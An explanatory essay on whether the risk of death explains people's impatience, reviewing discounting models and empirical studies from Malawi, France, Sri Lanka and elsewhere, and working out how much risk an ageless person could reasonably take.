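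Suppose a farmer stores grain without knowing how safe the store is. The yearly hazard of losing the grain is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. Averaging over the two possibilities, she has an 86% chance of still having it after one year, so she should discount the first year by 14%. Her chance is 43% after ten years and 42% after eleven, so she should discount the eleventh year by only about 3%. The discount falls because, if the grain has lasted ten years, the store is almost certainly the safe kind.

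Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out Sozou's general result. If f(λ) is how likely a person thinks each hazard λ is, the chance that the reward is still there after *t* years is

∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This holds exactly when f(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k). *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* also uses this distribution when it restates the argument. Under it, low hazards are the most likely and the average hazard is *k*. The discount rate starts at *k* and falls to k/(1 + kt) after *t* years. If *k* is 10% a year, the rate falls to 5% after ten years and 1.7% after fifty. A reward fifty years away keeps 17% of its value, but with a known hazard of 10% a year it would keep less than 1%.

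A person who discounts in this way would take $100 now over $107 in a year, but would choose $107 in eleven years over $100 in ten. When the ten years are up, she should still be willing to wait the extra year, because a promise that has lasted that long is probably safer than average. Sozou's argument can therefore explain why the discount rate falls with delay, but not why people plan to save next year and then spend the money when the time comes.

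Death is a poor candidate for the unknown hazard. However uncertain a person is about her risk of dying, her discount rate starts at the average hazard and can only fall from there, so uncertainty cannot make a small risk of death produce strong impatience. Ageing should also produce the opposite pattern, with distant years discounted more steeply than near ones, because a 30-year-old is less likely to die this year than in any later year.

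### The size of the gap

*Time is money. Waiting costs explain why selection favors steeper time discounting* (Mell, Baumard and André, 2019) reports that people in the 53-country survey discounted a reward by 46% over one year, while the average risk of dying in those countries was 0.148% a year. On those figures, the risk of death accounts for about 0.32% of the discounting (0.148 divided by 46). The paper gives the share as 0.13%, which does not follow from its numbers. Converting both figures to continuous rates gives 0.24%, nearly twice the published share. The error does not affect the paper's argument, because all three shares are far below 1%.

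*Stuff goes wrong, so act now* (Riis-Vestergaard and Haushofer, 2017) concludes that the risk of death is not the main reason poorer people seem less patient. For death alone to explain discounting of 46% a year, people would have to expect to live only about another 19 months.

Other measurements of discounting are lower. A meta-analysis of experiments by Matousek, Havranek and Irsova put the average at about 33% a year, and Robson and Samuelson cite estimates from household data that start at 12%. The table shows the share of each rate that death could explain, using the modern risk of death and two of the forager death rates given earlier.

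| Yearly risk of death | Share of 46% discounting | Share of 33% discounting | Share of 12% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.148% (the 53 countries) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 1.3% (foragers) | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| 2.3% (the Hiwi before 1960) | 5% | 7% | 19% |

The forager rows matter because natural selection might have fixed people's impatience under ancestral death rates. But even if people still discounted as if they faced the Hiwi death rate, that rate would explain at most 5% to 7% of the impatience seen in experiments. Death explains a larger share in the 12% column, which deserves consideration because discount rates measured in experiments vary with the kind of reward and poorly predict behaviour outside the laboratory. People may therefore be more patient in their own lives than when an experimenter offers them money. Even in that column, though, death explains only about 1% of impatience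 at modern death rates.

Adult death rates have fallen since forager times. If people discounted mainly because they might die, and adjusted to the risk around them, a young Swiss adult would now wait a year for a few extra cents on $100. People in rich countries usually demand far more, so most of their impatience over short delays must come from something else.

### Other reasons not to wait

A reward can be certain to arrive and still be worth much less later. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, bring the possible reasons together in a single rule. A person should wait as long as the reward is growing faster than her discount rate, and take it when the two rates become equal. If R(t) is the size of the reward at time *t* and G(t) is the weight she gives to that time, then its present value is V(t) = R(t)G(t), and

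growth rate of V = growth rate of R − discount rate

Suppose a wood adds the same volume of timber every year. After 10 years it is growing at 10% a year, and after 20 years at 5%, because the same addition is a smaller share of the total. An owner who discounts at 5% should cut it after 20 years, and one who discounts at 1% should wait 100 years.

An observer who sees the trees cut early cannot tell which rate is responsible, because the owner may be impatient or may know that disease has slowed the trees' growth. Experiments that offer a fixed sum of money only partly avoid this problem, since people differ in what they could do with the money in the meantime.

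Mell and colleagues built their explanation on that difference. In their model, an individual can put resources into having children or into building up what they call capital, which includes her own body and things like a shelter or a car. Capital makes her more productive or less likely to die. If she has to wait for a resource, she loses what the capital built with it would have brought in during the delay. She loses this even if the resource is certain to arrive and she is certain to live until it does.

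The model assumes that each addition to a person's capital helps less than the one before, so people who have little should be the least willing to wait. Someone sleeping on the street could use a small sum to find a room, where she could sleep and wash, and then look for work. The same sum would hardly change the life of someone with a house and savings. Mell and colleagues also cite an episode of the television series *Atlanta*, in which Earnest wants $90 for his phone from a pawn shop. A friend talks him into a chain of trades that should pay $800 in eight months, even though Earnest needs money to eat that day.

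The model also predicts that people will be patient, even if they are badly off, in places where nothing they buy or build can improve their lives much, because they lose little by waiting. But poor people usually discount the future more steeply than rich people, so Mell and colleagues infer that poverty mostly means starting with little in places where having more would help.

Growth lost by waiting can also explain only some impatience. In the model, individuals put everything into growth first and then into having children. Once they stop growing, a delayed resource loses value only through the risk of death, which produces only the very small numbers in the table. The explanation therefore works for adults only if they still have something worth building, such as a business or a deposit on a home. It can account for discounting of 46% only if having $100 now would leave a person as well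 off as having $185 in a year. That is plausible for someone who is about to lose her flat because she is $100 short, but not for a student with savings.

Death also affects impatience indirectly. If the model assumes a constant death rate, individuals stop growing when the return on further growth falls to that rate. If the death rate were lower, people would build up capital for longer and end up with more of it. Longer lives might therefore make people more patient by making them better off, even though the lower risk of death would make little difference by itself.

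Tannira and Bettencourt show that people near subsistence should be reluctant to wait even if they discount the future no more than anyone else. Suppose a person needs $100 a week to survive. If she has $110, giving up $10 now for a larger sum later leaves her with just enough to live on. She will save only if the return exceeds her discount rate. Under a standard assumption about how much people gain from extra spending, for her spending to grow by the same percentage as that of someone with no minimum to meet, that excess must be about eleven times as large. For someone with $1,000 a week, it need be only about 1.1 times as large. An experimenter would mistake the first person's lack of spare money for extreme impatience.

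Volatile rewards can have a similar effect. If a reward grows on average at a rate *g* with volatility σ, a person whose aversion to risk is η should treat it as growing at only

g − ησ²/2

With a volatility of 30% a year and a moderate risk aversion of 2, the penalty is nine percentage points, about sixty times the risk of death in the 53 countries. At that rate, a herd that grows by an average of 5% a year would not be worth keeping for later, even for someone certain to live. This may explain why people in unstable places sell or eat what they have. It explains less about the experiments, where the later payment is a fixed sum and the corresponding risk is that the experimenter won't pay.

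These models show that causes other than death could produce strong impatience, but they do not measure how much of the 33% or 46% each cause explains. They also make it harder to attribute impatience in poor places to death, because people there usually also have less and face more unstable incomes.

### Impatience at different ages

The risk of death rises so steeply with age that its effect on patience should be easy to see. In the mortality curve that Tannira and Bettencourt use for working life, the part due to ageing doubles about every eight years. At that rate, a Swiss risk of 0.04% at age 30 would rise roughly thirtyfold, to about 1.3% at 70. If death were the main cause of impatience, people should become steadily less patient throughout adult life.

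As people age, they become more patient and then less patient. Tannira and Bettencourt report that a 2023 meta-analysis by Lu, Yao, Zhou and Wang found a U-shaped pattern, with discounting lowest in the middle of life. *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting* (Lu, Lu and Lu, 2022) found the same pattern among 242 Chinese adults aged 18 to 69. Each participant made seven choices between a sum of money now and a larger sum after a delay of four days to about two and a half years.

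Death cannot explain why people discount the future less in middle age than in youth, because the risk of death rises over those years. The cost of waiting explains it better, since young adults usually own little and can gain a lot from an early payment.

The increase in discounting in later life matches the rising risk of death, and Lu and colleagues found that older people in poor physical health felt older and discounted more. But by age 70 the risk of death adds only about one percentage point to the yearly discount rate, whereas measured rates are tens of per cent. People in poor health may also expect to enjoy money less later, even if they live to receive it. And the oldest people in the Chinese sample grew up in a much poorer country than the youngest did, which could have affected their patience. A survey done at one time cannot separate that effect from ageing.

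Evolutionary models disagree about how impatience changes with age, so they don't settle how much of it death can explain. Rogers expected young adults to discount the future most steeply and older people less. In *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, Chu, Chien and Lee (2010) predict a U-shape with age from a model that includes body growth. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) find that when parents can pass resources to their children, the young may be "too impatient" and the old "too patient".

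Tannira and Bettencourt say that a U-shape in impatience arises naturally when rewards grow more slowly with age while the risk of death rises. But both changes give people less reason to wait as they get older, so they could explain why patience declines in later life but not why it improves before that.

### One year and fifty years

The risk of death compounds, so it can be negligible over one year and large over fifty. The table compares an annual risk of 1%, close to that of an adult forager, with one of 0.05%, close to that of a young adult in a rich country. Each entry is the weight a person should give to a future reward if the chance of dying first is her only reason to discount it.

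| Delay | Weight at a 1% hazard | Weight at a 0.05% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.9995 |
| 10 years | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 50 years | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 100 years | 0.37 | 0.95 |

At the higher hazard, $105 in a year is worth $103.96 now, and at the lower one it is worth $104.95. Both are more than $100, so a person who takes $100 now instead has some other reason, and removing 95% of her risk of death will rarely change her choice. Over fifty years, the same change matters a great deal. At the higher hazard, she should give something up now only if she will get at least 65% more back, but at the lower one 3% more is enough.

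Retirement is one long-range choice that death may already visibly affect. In another of Tannira and Bettencourt's examples, a worker's wages rise quickly at first and then level off, and the risk of death is her only reason to discount the future. The best age to retire is then between 62 and 67, close to when Americans actually retire, and it is later for people with more education, whose wages keep rising for longer. But to get these ages, Tannira and Bettencourt had to assume that the risk of death at age 65 is about 0.7% a year, when it is actually between 1% and 1.6%.

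How much a longer life would change people's distant plans depends on how much they discount the future for other reasons. If they discount it by 2% a year for those reasons, cutting the annual risk of death from 1% to 0.05% raises the weight on a reward fifty years away from 0.22 to 0.36. If people discounted every future year by 46%, a reward fifty years away would be worth almost nothing to them at either level of risk. The survey of 53 countries suggests that they discount distant years by less than that. It is hard to learn how much less from experiments like the Chinese one, in which nobody had to wait even three years.

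## What people do when they believe death is nearer or further away

When people come to expect longer lives, they save more and keep their children in school longer. There is much less evidence that they become more patient.

People can act differently even when they want the same things. Suppose a course costs $1,000 and would raise a woman's earnings by $100 a year, and she discounts the future by 5% a year. If she expects to work for another 10 years, the extra earnings are worth $772 to her now, so she should turn the course down. If she expects to work for another 20, they are worth $1,246, so she should take it. She is equally patient in both cases, but in the second she receives the extra earnings for more years.

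To show that people's patience itself had changed, researchers would have to find them more willing to wait even through a delay they were almost certain to survive anyway, such as three months. Psychologists have often measured this kind of patience, but usually after reminding people of death, which gives them no reason to expect a longer or shorter life. Economists have studied people whose lifespans changed, but they mostly recorded saving and schooling rather than patience.

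### Reminders of death in the laboratory

The weakest evidence comes from experiments in which students spend a few minutes reading or writing about death. In the first experiment of *The Influence of Mortality and Socioeconomic Status on Risk and Delayed Rewards* (2011), Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues had 97 students read either a fake *New York Times* story about rising violence and death in the United States or a story about a person looking for lost keys. The students then made 42 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble, such as a 20% chance of $1,000. Students who felt they had grown up relatively poor gambled more after the story about violence. Those who felt they had grown up relatively rich gambled slightly less, but that difference could have been chance. Both differences were clear in a second experiment with 71 students.

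The 71 students also chose between $100 tomorrow and a larger sum, from $110 to $170, in 90 days. After the violent story, students who grew up poorer leaned towards taking the $100, and students who grew up richer leaned towards waiting. A third experiment, with 44 students, produced the same pattern when Griskevicius and colleagues classified childhoods by family income.

The results on patience are fragile. The loss of patience among poorer students was not statistically significant by the usual standard in either experiment, and the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes it easier for an effect in the predicted direction to count as significant. On a two-sided test, chance would produce a contrast between poorer and richer students as large as the one in the second experiment about 8% of the time.

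If the pattern is real, it is a case of calibrated dependence, in which childhood sets how adults respond to danger. But the story gave no information about how long participants would live. In an earlier test, it made the world seem less safe and less certain. A student who expects disorder might take the money tomorrow because she doubts anyone will pay her in 90 days, even if she is sure she will be alive then.

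Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, used a more personal prompt and found the opposite effect. They asked 118 students to write about either their own death or a painful dental procedure. Psychologists call the death prompt *mortality salience*, and developed it to test terror management theory, an account of how people defend themselves against the fear of death. The students then chose between an imaginary $50 now and a larger sum in three months. Those who had written about death would wait for $66.67 on average, while the others wanted $72.84.

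Even the more patient group discounted at a rate equivalent to 68% a year, compared with 78% for the other group. Kelley and Schmeichel suggest that thinking about one's own death encourages abstract, long-range thought, while news of general danger makes people concentrate on surviving now. This explanation might reconcile their result with the earlier one, but they did not test it.

The effect also failed to replicate in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* (Tunney and Raybould, 2022), which gave the same writing task to 189 people online. The difference in patience was small, not statistically significant, and in the opposite direction. Tunney and Raybould calculated that 160 people would be enough to detect the original effect. They also found that Kelley and Schmeichel had miscalculated the discount rates. Students who never accepted the delayed money,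 and so were the least patient, had scores that implied no impatience. Correcting this made the original effect slightly larger, so the mistake does not explain why the replication failed.

Tunney and Raybould tried to replicate a study by Griskevicius and colleagues that is related to the 2011 experiments with the violent story. In the original study, pictures of economic recession made people from poorer childhoods less patient and people from richer childhoods more patient. The pictures had neither effect among 238 people online. People from the richest childhoods were less patient after seeing recession than after seeing abundance, but that comparison included only 38 people. The replication was not exact, since the original study used pictures of nature as its comparison and a different set of choices about money. Recession is also a sign of scarcity rather than of death. The failure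 still counts against the 2011 results to some extent, because both studies assume that a brief cue affects people from rich and poor childhoods in opposite ways.

### Dangerous places and effort on health

Outside the laboratory, researchers can study people who have lived with danger for years, but those people differ from others in many ways. In a 1997 comparison of Chicago neighbourhoods, cited by Griskevicius and colleagues, Margo Wilson and Martin Daly found that the median age of women giving birth was 27.3 in the ten neighbourhoods with the longest life expectancy and 22.6 in the ten with the shortest. Mothers' ages are only indirect evidence about patience, and poverty could explain the difference.

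People who have lost someone close also give less weight to future rewards, according to a study cited in *Does higher perceived risk of morbidity and mortality decrease risk-taking?* (Boon-Falleur, Dormont and Chevallier, 2022). Bereavement reminds people of death, but it can also leave them with less income, sleep and help at home, any of which could make waiting harder.

Brown and Pepper (2024) argue in *The Uncontrollable Mortality Risk Hypothesis* that people who think they are likely to die from causes beyond their control have less reason to look after their health. They suggest this partly explains why poorer people smoke more and exercise less, even in countries where health care is free. The idea comes from a 2010 model by Daniel Nettle, in which effort put into health leaves less for other things a person values.

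Suppose healthy habits raise a woman's chance of avoiding preventable causes of death until she is 75 from 70% to 90%. If other dangers kill 10% of people before that age, the habits raise her chance of reaching 75 from 63% to 81%, a gain of 18 percentage points. If other dangers kill half of all people before 75, the habits raise her chance from 35% to 45%, a gain of only 10 points. She gives up the same cigarettes and free evenings in both places, but gets little more than half the benefit in the more dangerous one. She could reasonably make less effort there while caring just as much about her health.

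The hypothesis therefore needs no change in what people value. It also implies what Brown and Pepper call a "double dividend of safety". Safer roads would save some lives directly and others by giving people more reason to take care of themselves.

Pepper and Nettle (2014), in *Perceived Extrinsic Mortality Risk and Reported Effort in Looking after Health*, tested the idea in a survey of 438 North American adults. By "extrinsic" they mean "uncontrollable", which researchers in this field now often say instead. They asked people to estimate their chance of living to 75 if they made every possible effort to stay healthy and safe. Someone who answered 80% had a perceived uncontrollable risk of 20%. People rated their actual effort 6.4 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, for every 10 points more of this risk.

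People who felt financially insecure also reported less effort, and this link disappeared once Pepper and Nettle allowed for uncontrollable risk. But the link was weak to begin with and was no longer statistically significant when they included respondents under 21. Income itself did not predict effort.

The much stronger link between perceived risk and effort could have other explanations. Each person gave both answers within a few minutes, so a gloomy mood could have affected both. A long-term smoker might also believe, correctly, that no effort now can undo all the damage. In that case, her low effort in the past would have caused her high uncontrollable risk.

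Brown and Pepper report that later surveys have repeatedly found the same link, but repeating a survey does not show which way the cause runs. In three experiments that come closer to showing this, Pepper and Nettle gave people invented forecasts of their own life expectancy, told them whether the forecasts depended on things they could control, and then offered them a healthy or an unhealthy food as a reward. What people heard about control influenced which food they chose. This is direct evidence that the belief affects behaviour, though choosing a snack is a much smaller decision than giving up smoking.

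Brown and Pepper also point to housing programmes in north-east England and Glasgow. After landlords and councils repaired damp, draughty or run-down homes, residents smoked less, and in Glasgow they became more likely to eat fruit and vegetables. Safety may have contributed, but so may comfort or lower stress, and none of these studies can separate their effects.

### Impatience can come before death

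Impatience may also shorten life, which would produce the same correlations. In *Temporal Discounting Is Associated with an Increased Risk of Mortality* (2013), Boyle, Yu and colleagues asked 406 older Americans without dementia to choose between $1,000 now and $1,100, $1,200 or $1,500 in a year. Sixty-two of them died during follow-up of up to five years. After adjustment for age, sex and education, the least patient people were about twice as likely to die as the most patient.

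Impatient people may have been more likely to die because they had smoked, skipped appointments or managed their money badly for decades. Yet the link between impatience and death remained after Boyle and colleagues adjusted for mental ability, vascular disease and risk factors such as smoking and diabetes. Early brain disease could have made some participants both more impulsive and more likely to die. Others may have sensed that they had little time left and chosen accordingly. This last explanation is the relevant one here, but the researchers had no good measure of how much time people thought they had.

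Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with a survey that compares impatience with death rates at one point in time. They need something that changes when people expect to die and is unrelated to their character or habits.

### France in the first wave of COVID-19

Boon-Falleur and colleagues looked for such a thing early in the pandemic. In June 2020, a few weeks after the first French lockdown ended, they surveyed 3,353 adults. People estimated their chances of catching the virus, becoming very ill and dying from it, each on a scale from 1% to 25%. They also chose between €100 today and a larger sum in a year, and between a guaranteed sum and a 50% chance of €300.

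Anxious people might both exaggerate the danger and avoid gambles, so comparing the two answers directly would be misleading. The researchers instead used the share of the population that had died of COVID-19 in each of 96 areas. They argued that the virus had at first spread largely by accident, for example through a single superspreading event in the east, so local deaths should be unrelated to residents' personalities. They could therefore use local deaths as an *instrument*, meaning that the analysis uses only the part of people's fear that varies with the local death rate.

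By this method, greater perceived danger made people less willing to take risks. A one-unit rise in the measure of perceived danger lowered the risk-taking score by 1.17, about three times the difference between people earning more than €3,000 a month and people earning €1,000 to €1,500. This estimate is surprisingly large, and it is valid only if local deaths influenced people's choices solely through their sense of their own danger. That assumption could be wrong, because a severe outbreak could also have affected their choices by threatening local businesses.

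This result concerns variance risk, not whether people took chances with their safety. It differs from the 2011 experiments, in which danger made students who grew up poorer gamble more. Boon-Falleur and colleagues suggest that people who expected to fall ill also expected medical bills or lost wages, which would be a good reason to avoid gambling with money even if their attitude to risk had not changed. Their measure combined infection, illness and death, so it cannot show that people were worried about death in particular.

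The survey found no clear effect on patience. The estimate based on local deaths was close to zero but too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. In a simpler analysis, people who saw very little danger and people who saw a great deal were both less patient than people in between. Fear of death might explain the impatience of those who saw a great deal of danger, but not of those who saw very little.

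### AIDS treatment in Malawi

The strongest studies concern people whose lifespans actually changed. AIDS had severely cut life expectancy in Malawi by 2004, when the government began offering free antiretroviral treatment. *Sustained 10-year gain in adult life expectancy following antiretroviral therapy roll-out* (Price, Glynn and colleagues, 2016) reports that adults in one rural northern area gained about ten years of life expectancy between 2005 and 2014.

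In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, Baranov and Kohler studied how rural Malawians responded to the arrival of AIDS treatment. They used a long-running survey of up to 4,000 people in 120 villages and followed the same people from 2006 to 2010. Treatment reached nearby clinics shortly before the 2008 interviews. These existing clinics added no staff or buildings for the programme, so the main change was that they now had the drugs. They compared people who lived near these clinics with people who lived further away, before and after treatment arrived.

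Having a clinic about 3 kilometres away rather than 9 made people 10 percentage points more likely to have any savings. They also spent more on their children's education, and their children completed about 0.3 more years of school. Their own estimates of their chances of survival rose by the equivalent of 6 years of life.

The effects were similar among people without HIV, so they did not come only from treatment keeping savers alive and healthy. Uninfected people also benefit from treatment being available, because a future infection is less likely to kill them. Earnings and spending on clothes, seed and fertilizer did not rise measurably, so the villages near clinics had not simply become richer.

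The timing suggests reasoned dependence. By the 2008 interviews, treatment had been available for only seven months on average, and AIDS develops slowly, so the drugs could have prevented only a small share of deaths. People seem to have changed their plans because they had learned that treatment was available nearby, before they could have seen a large drop in funerals. Relief from fear may also have contributed, and Baranov and Kohler say they cannot rule out that better mental health explains part of the effect.

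The researchers did not measure patience, and their results could occur without a change in it. A longer life gives a child more years to use her schooling. In theory, it could either raise or lower saving. Someone who expects to grow old may save for the years when she can no longer work, but someone who expects more healthy working years may need to save less. People might also have saved for the bus fares and lost wages that treatment would cost them. The rise in saving therefore shows a change in behaviour but is little evidence of a change in preferences.

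The survey also complicates the comparison between impatience and death rates, because people on average overestimated their risk of dying. Before treatment arrived, interviewers asked them to estimate their chance of dying within five years by moving up to ten beans from one plate to another. The average answer was 39%, compared with about 10% in life tables for people in their late thirties. Most respondents knew people who had recently died of AIDS, and they typically went to three funerals a month.

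A five-year risk of 39% is about 9% a year, roughly sixty times the actual risk of death in the survey of 53 countries. A risk that high would account for about a fifth of the 46% discounting found there. Where people greatly overestimate their risk, fear of death could therefore explain much more impatience than actual death rates do.

### When good news about survival does not feel personal

If people are so pessimistic, correcting them might change their behaviour. In *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (2024), Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues tried this with 1,481 Malawians aged 45 and over in 115 villages. They randomly chose about half the villages to receive the information. People there watched three short films in which local actors explained that Malawians now live longer, and saw a chart of how many out of ten people of their own age and sex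 would be alive in five and ten years.

A year later they took fewer sexual risks. Among them, 6.4% had several partners and had not used a condom the last time they had sex, compared with 7.6% in the other villages, and 36.1% had not had sex in the past year, compared with 33.3%. Pregnancies and births also fell, which makes it less likely that people were just telling the interviewers what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear.

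Ciancio and colleagues asked people about their beliefs two weeks and a year after the films. Both times, viewers' estimates of their own survival were no higher than those of people who had seen no film, so the results do not show that people who expect to live longer take better care of themselves. But viewers now thought that people with HIV lived longer, so that more potential partners would be infected and having several partners would be more dangerous.

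The trial therefore doesn't test the effect of expecting a longer life, and it shows how easily researchers could mistake another effect for that one. To show that expecting a longer life changes behaviour, researchers need to know both that people behaved differently after good news about survival and that they applied the news to themselves.

People may resist changing their beliefs about how long they will live. Ciancio and colleagues suggest that people trust what they know about their own health and habits more than a statistic about others, and that traditional beliefs also play a part. Baranov and Kohler cite an earlier study in which even learning an HIV test result only briefly changed people's beliefs about whether they were infected, and had no detectable effect on saving. News about lifespans can change people's plans only if they believe it applies to them. In Malawi, a nearby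 clinic with HIV drugs seems to have convinced people that they would live longer, whereas films and charts did not.

### Schooling when lives lengthen or shorten

The clearest effects are on education, where economists have studied both longer and shorter lives. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney's *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments* examines Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, when ambulances, midwives, free hospitals and new drugs made childbirth far safer. Maternal deaths per hundred births fell from 1.8 to 0.5. Before the decline, a girl's lifetime risk of dying in childbirth was about 9%, because women had five children on average.

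Deaths in childbirth fell more in some of the country's 19 districts than in others, and the fall directly affected only girls' future lives. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney therefore looked at whether girls' schooling rose more than boys' in the districts where these deaths fell most. Comparing girls with boys removes the effect of anything that helped both equally, such as a new school or less malaria.

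Safer childbirth added 1.5 years to a 15-year-old girl's expected years of life before age 65. Girls in the affected generation got 0.17 more years of schooling, a rise of 4%, and their literacy rate rose by one percentage point. Each extra year of expected life came with about 0.11 more years of school.

Few other explanations fit the result. Malaria can keep a sick child out of class, but childbirth kills women after they have left school. Fewer girls lost their mothers, but the change was too small to explain the result. Safer childbirth could also have led girls to plan for more children, which might have raised or lowered the value of schooling. The main gap in the evidence is that nobody asked Sri Lankan parents how long they expected their daughters to live. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney assume that parents noticed the decline in maternal deaths, which is plausible because the danger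 was so large and visible.

In Malawi, Baranov and Kohler made a similar estimate from the difference between boys' and girls' gains in life expectancy. They found about 0.1 years more schooling for each extra year a child could expect to live, almost the same as in Sri Lanka.

Huntington disease, an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age, offers a way to test how people act when they expect a shorter life. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who started with the same risk, some of whom turned out to have the disease. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. A 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with about 10% lower college attendance.

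Children inherit the mutation by chance, so differences in family background are less likely to bias this comparison than most. But the disease shortens healthy working life as well as life itself, and it may affect concentration or mood before anyone recognizes it. Some people may have left education because studying had become harder, rather than because they expected fewer years to use what they learned.

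All three results are consistent with people keeping the same preferences and responding to new odds of survival. In Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney's model, parents choose more schooling for a daughter who will live longer, even though their discount rate stays fixed. The findings don't rule out a change in patience as well, but they can be explained without one.

### From a few extra years to thousands

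These effects come from adding or removing a few years of life, and they cannot simply be scaled up. At 0.1 years of schooling for each extra year of life, someone who gained 2,500 years would spend 250 of them in school. People will not study for that long, partly because extra study eventually teaches them less, and partly because they discount earnings in the very distant future.

If the woman of 30 expects to work until she is 70 and discounts future earnings at 5% a year, the course that raises her earnings by $100 a year is worth $1,716 to her. If she stops ageing, faces the Swiss death risk of 0.04% a year and can work for as long as she lives, the course is worth $1,983, which is only 16% more even though she can expect to work for thousands of extra years.

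A woman of 60 who had planned to retire at 70 would gain far more. The course was worth $772 to her, but it would be worth about $1,800 if she stopped ageing at 60, with a death risk of about 0.5% a year. So if people kept a discount rate of 5%, ending ageing would change the education and careers of older people much more than those of the young.

At a discount rate of 1%, the 30-year-old woman would also change her plans a great deal, because agelessness would nearly triple the value of the course, from $3,283 to about $9,600.

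## How much risk a long life makes it reasonable to take

A person who did not age would lose thousands of years in a fatal accident, instead of a few decades. The prospect of that loss would make her extremely cautious only if she cared about distant years almost as much as about the next one.

Suppose a year of life is worth *u* to her. She faces a constant yearly hazard λ, and she discounts future years at a rate ρ for reasons other than the risk of death. Her whole future is then worth

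V = u/(ρ + λ)

If a person values future years as much as present ones, cutting her annual risk of death from 1% to 0.05% raises the value of her future from 100 good years to 2,000. If she discounts future years by 3% a year, the same cut raises it only from the equivalent of 25 good years to about 33.

| Yearly discount rate | Worth of the future at a 1% hazard | Worth of the future at a 0.05% hazard | Increase |
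|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 times |
| 0.1% | 91 | 667 | 7.3 times |
| 1% | 50 | 95 | 1.9 times |
| 3% | 25 | 33 | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 9.1 | 10.0 | 1.1 times |

A small risk of death is reasonable if the benefit to her is worth more than the risk multiplied by V. Suppose a day's climbing carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Without discounting, the climb has to be worth about four good days to her at the higher hazard and 73 at the lower. At a 3% discount rate, it has to be worth 22 hours of good life at the higher hazard and 29 at the lower.

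Dangerous habits are even worse for a patient ageless person. Climbing every week would add about 0.5 percentage points to her yearly risk of death. Someone who would otherwise live exactly 50 more years would lose about six of them on average. If an ageless woman's yearly risk were otherwise 0.05%, her life expectancy would fall from 2,000 years to about 175.

Nobody knows which row of the table fits most people, because ρ here covers only how much less people care about later years of life, and measured discount rates reflect much more than that.

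### What people pay for safety

Economists measure caution by what people will pay to avoid danger. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they spend $10 million and save one life on average. Economists call that $10 million the *value of a statistical life*. The figure applies only to small risks, so it doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

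In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reports that US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, an American should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

Suppose the $10 million is what life is worth to a woman who is certain to live 40 more years. If she doesn't discount future years, each is worth $250,000. An ageless life with a 0.05% risk of death each year would last 2,000 years on average, so it would be worth $500 million. She should then pay up to $50,000 to avoid the 1-in-10,000 risk, instead of $1,000, provided she can borrow against centuries of earnings. If she discounts by 3% a year, the ageless life is worth about $14 million, and she should pay about $1,400.

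Greater wealth could raise that payment more than agelessness does. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Under one of the paper's standard assumptions about how quickly extra spending loses its value, doubling a woman's consumption makes each year of her life only about 8% better. But an extra dollar is then worth only a quarter as much to her, so she should pay more than four times as much for the same safety. Her greater wealth therefore gives her good reason to buy a safer car, but hardly any new reason to give up a risky climb that costs no money.

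### Why ageless people might be less careful

Apart from discounting, the formula values the 1,500th year of life as much as the coming year. Health economists usually find that extra years matter less to people who already expect many. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes a typical case from their estimates, in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. A life 20 times as long is then worth about nine times as much. But the estimates come from people with ordinary lifespans and may not hold over centuries.

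Bostrom also considers the view that a person has had a full life by about 70 and gains little from living longer. If that were right, agelessness would give people little reason to be more careful. He thinks much of the view's appeal comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age now. Even in those conditions, many old people want more time. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence against a limit at 70, but it is of little help in judging how much a healthy person would value a 900th year.

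She might also care less about a distant self who had forgotten her friends and abandoned her projects. If her concern halved with each century into the future, cutting her annual risk of death from 1% to 0.05% would raise the value of her future from 59 good years to 135, so she would become more careful, but not twenty times more careful.

People may not follow the formula at all. A 20-year-old has far more years to lose than a 75-year-old, yet young drivers are notorious for speeding. The formula describes how much risk would be reasonable for an ageless woman, given what she cares about, but her inherited fears and old habits would not change just because its result did.

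### Gambling on a long life

The same arithmetic can justify great danger when a long life is the prize. Suppose someone with 40 certain years left can take a treatment that either kills her at once or leaves her ageless with a yearly hazard of 0.1%. She should take it if the risk of death is below

1 − (worth of her future without treatment)/(worth of her future if it succeeds)

Without discounting, she compares 40 years with 1,000, so the break-even risk is 96%. At a 3% discount rate, the 40 years are worth 23.3 years and the ageless life 32.3, so the break-even risk falls to about 28%.

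| Yearly discount rate | Break-even risk with 40 certain years left | Break-even risk with 10 certain years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 64% | 90% |
| 3% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 1% | 36% |

A woman who gave every future year full weight would risk almost anything for a treatment that made her ageless and hardly anything afterwards, even though her values had stayed the same. If she were impatient and gave later years less weight, her willingness to take risks would change much less, because she would see less to gain from the treatment and less to lose afterwards.

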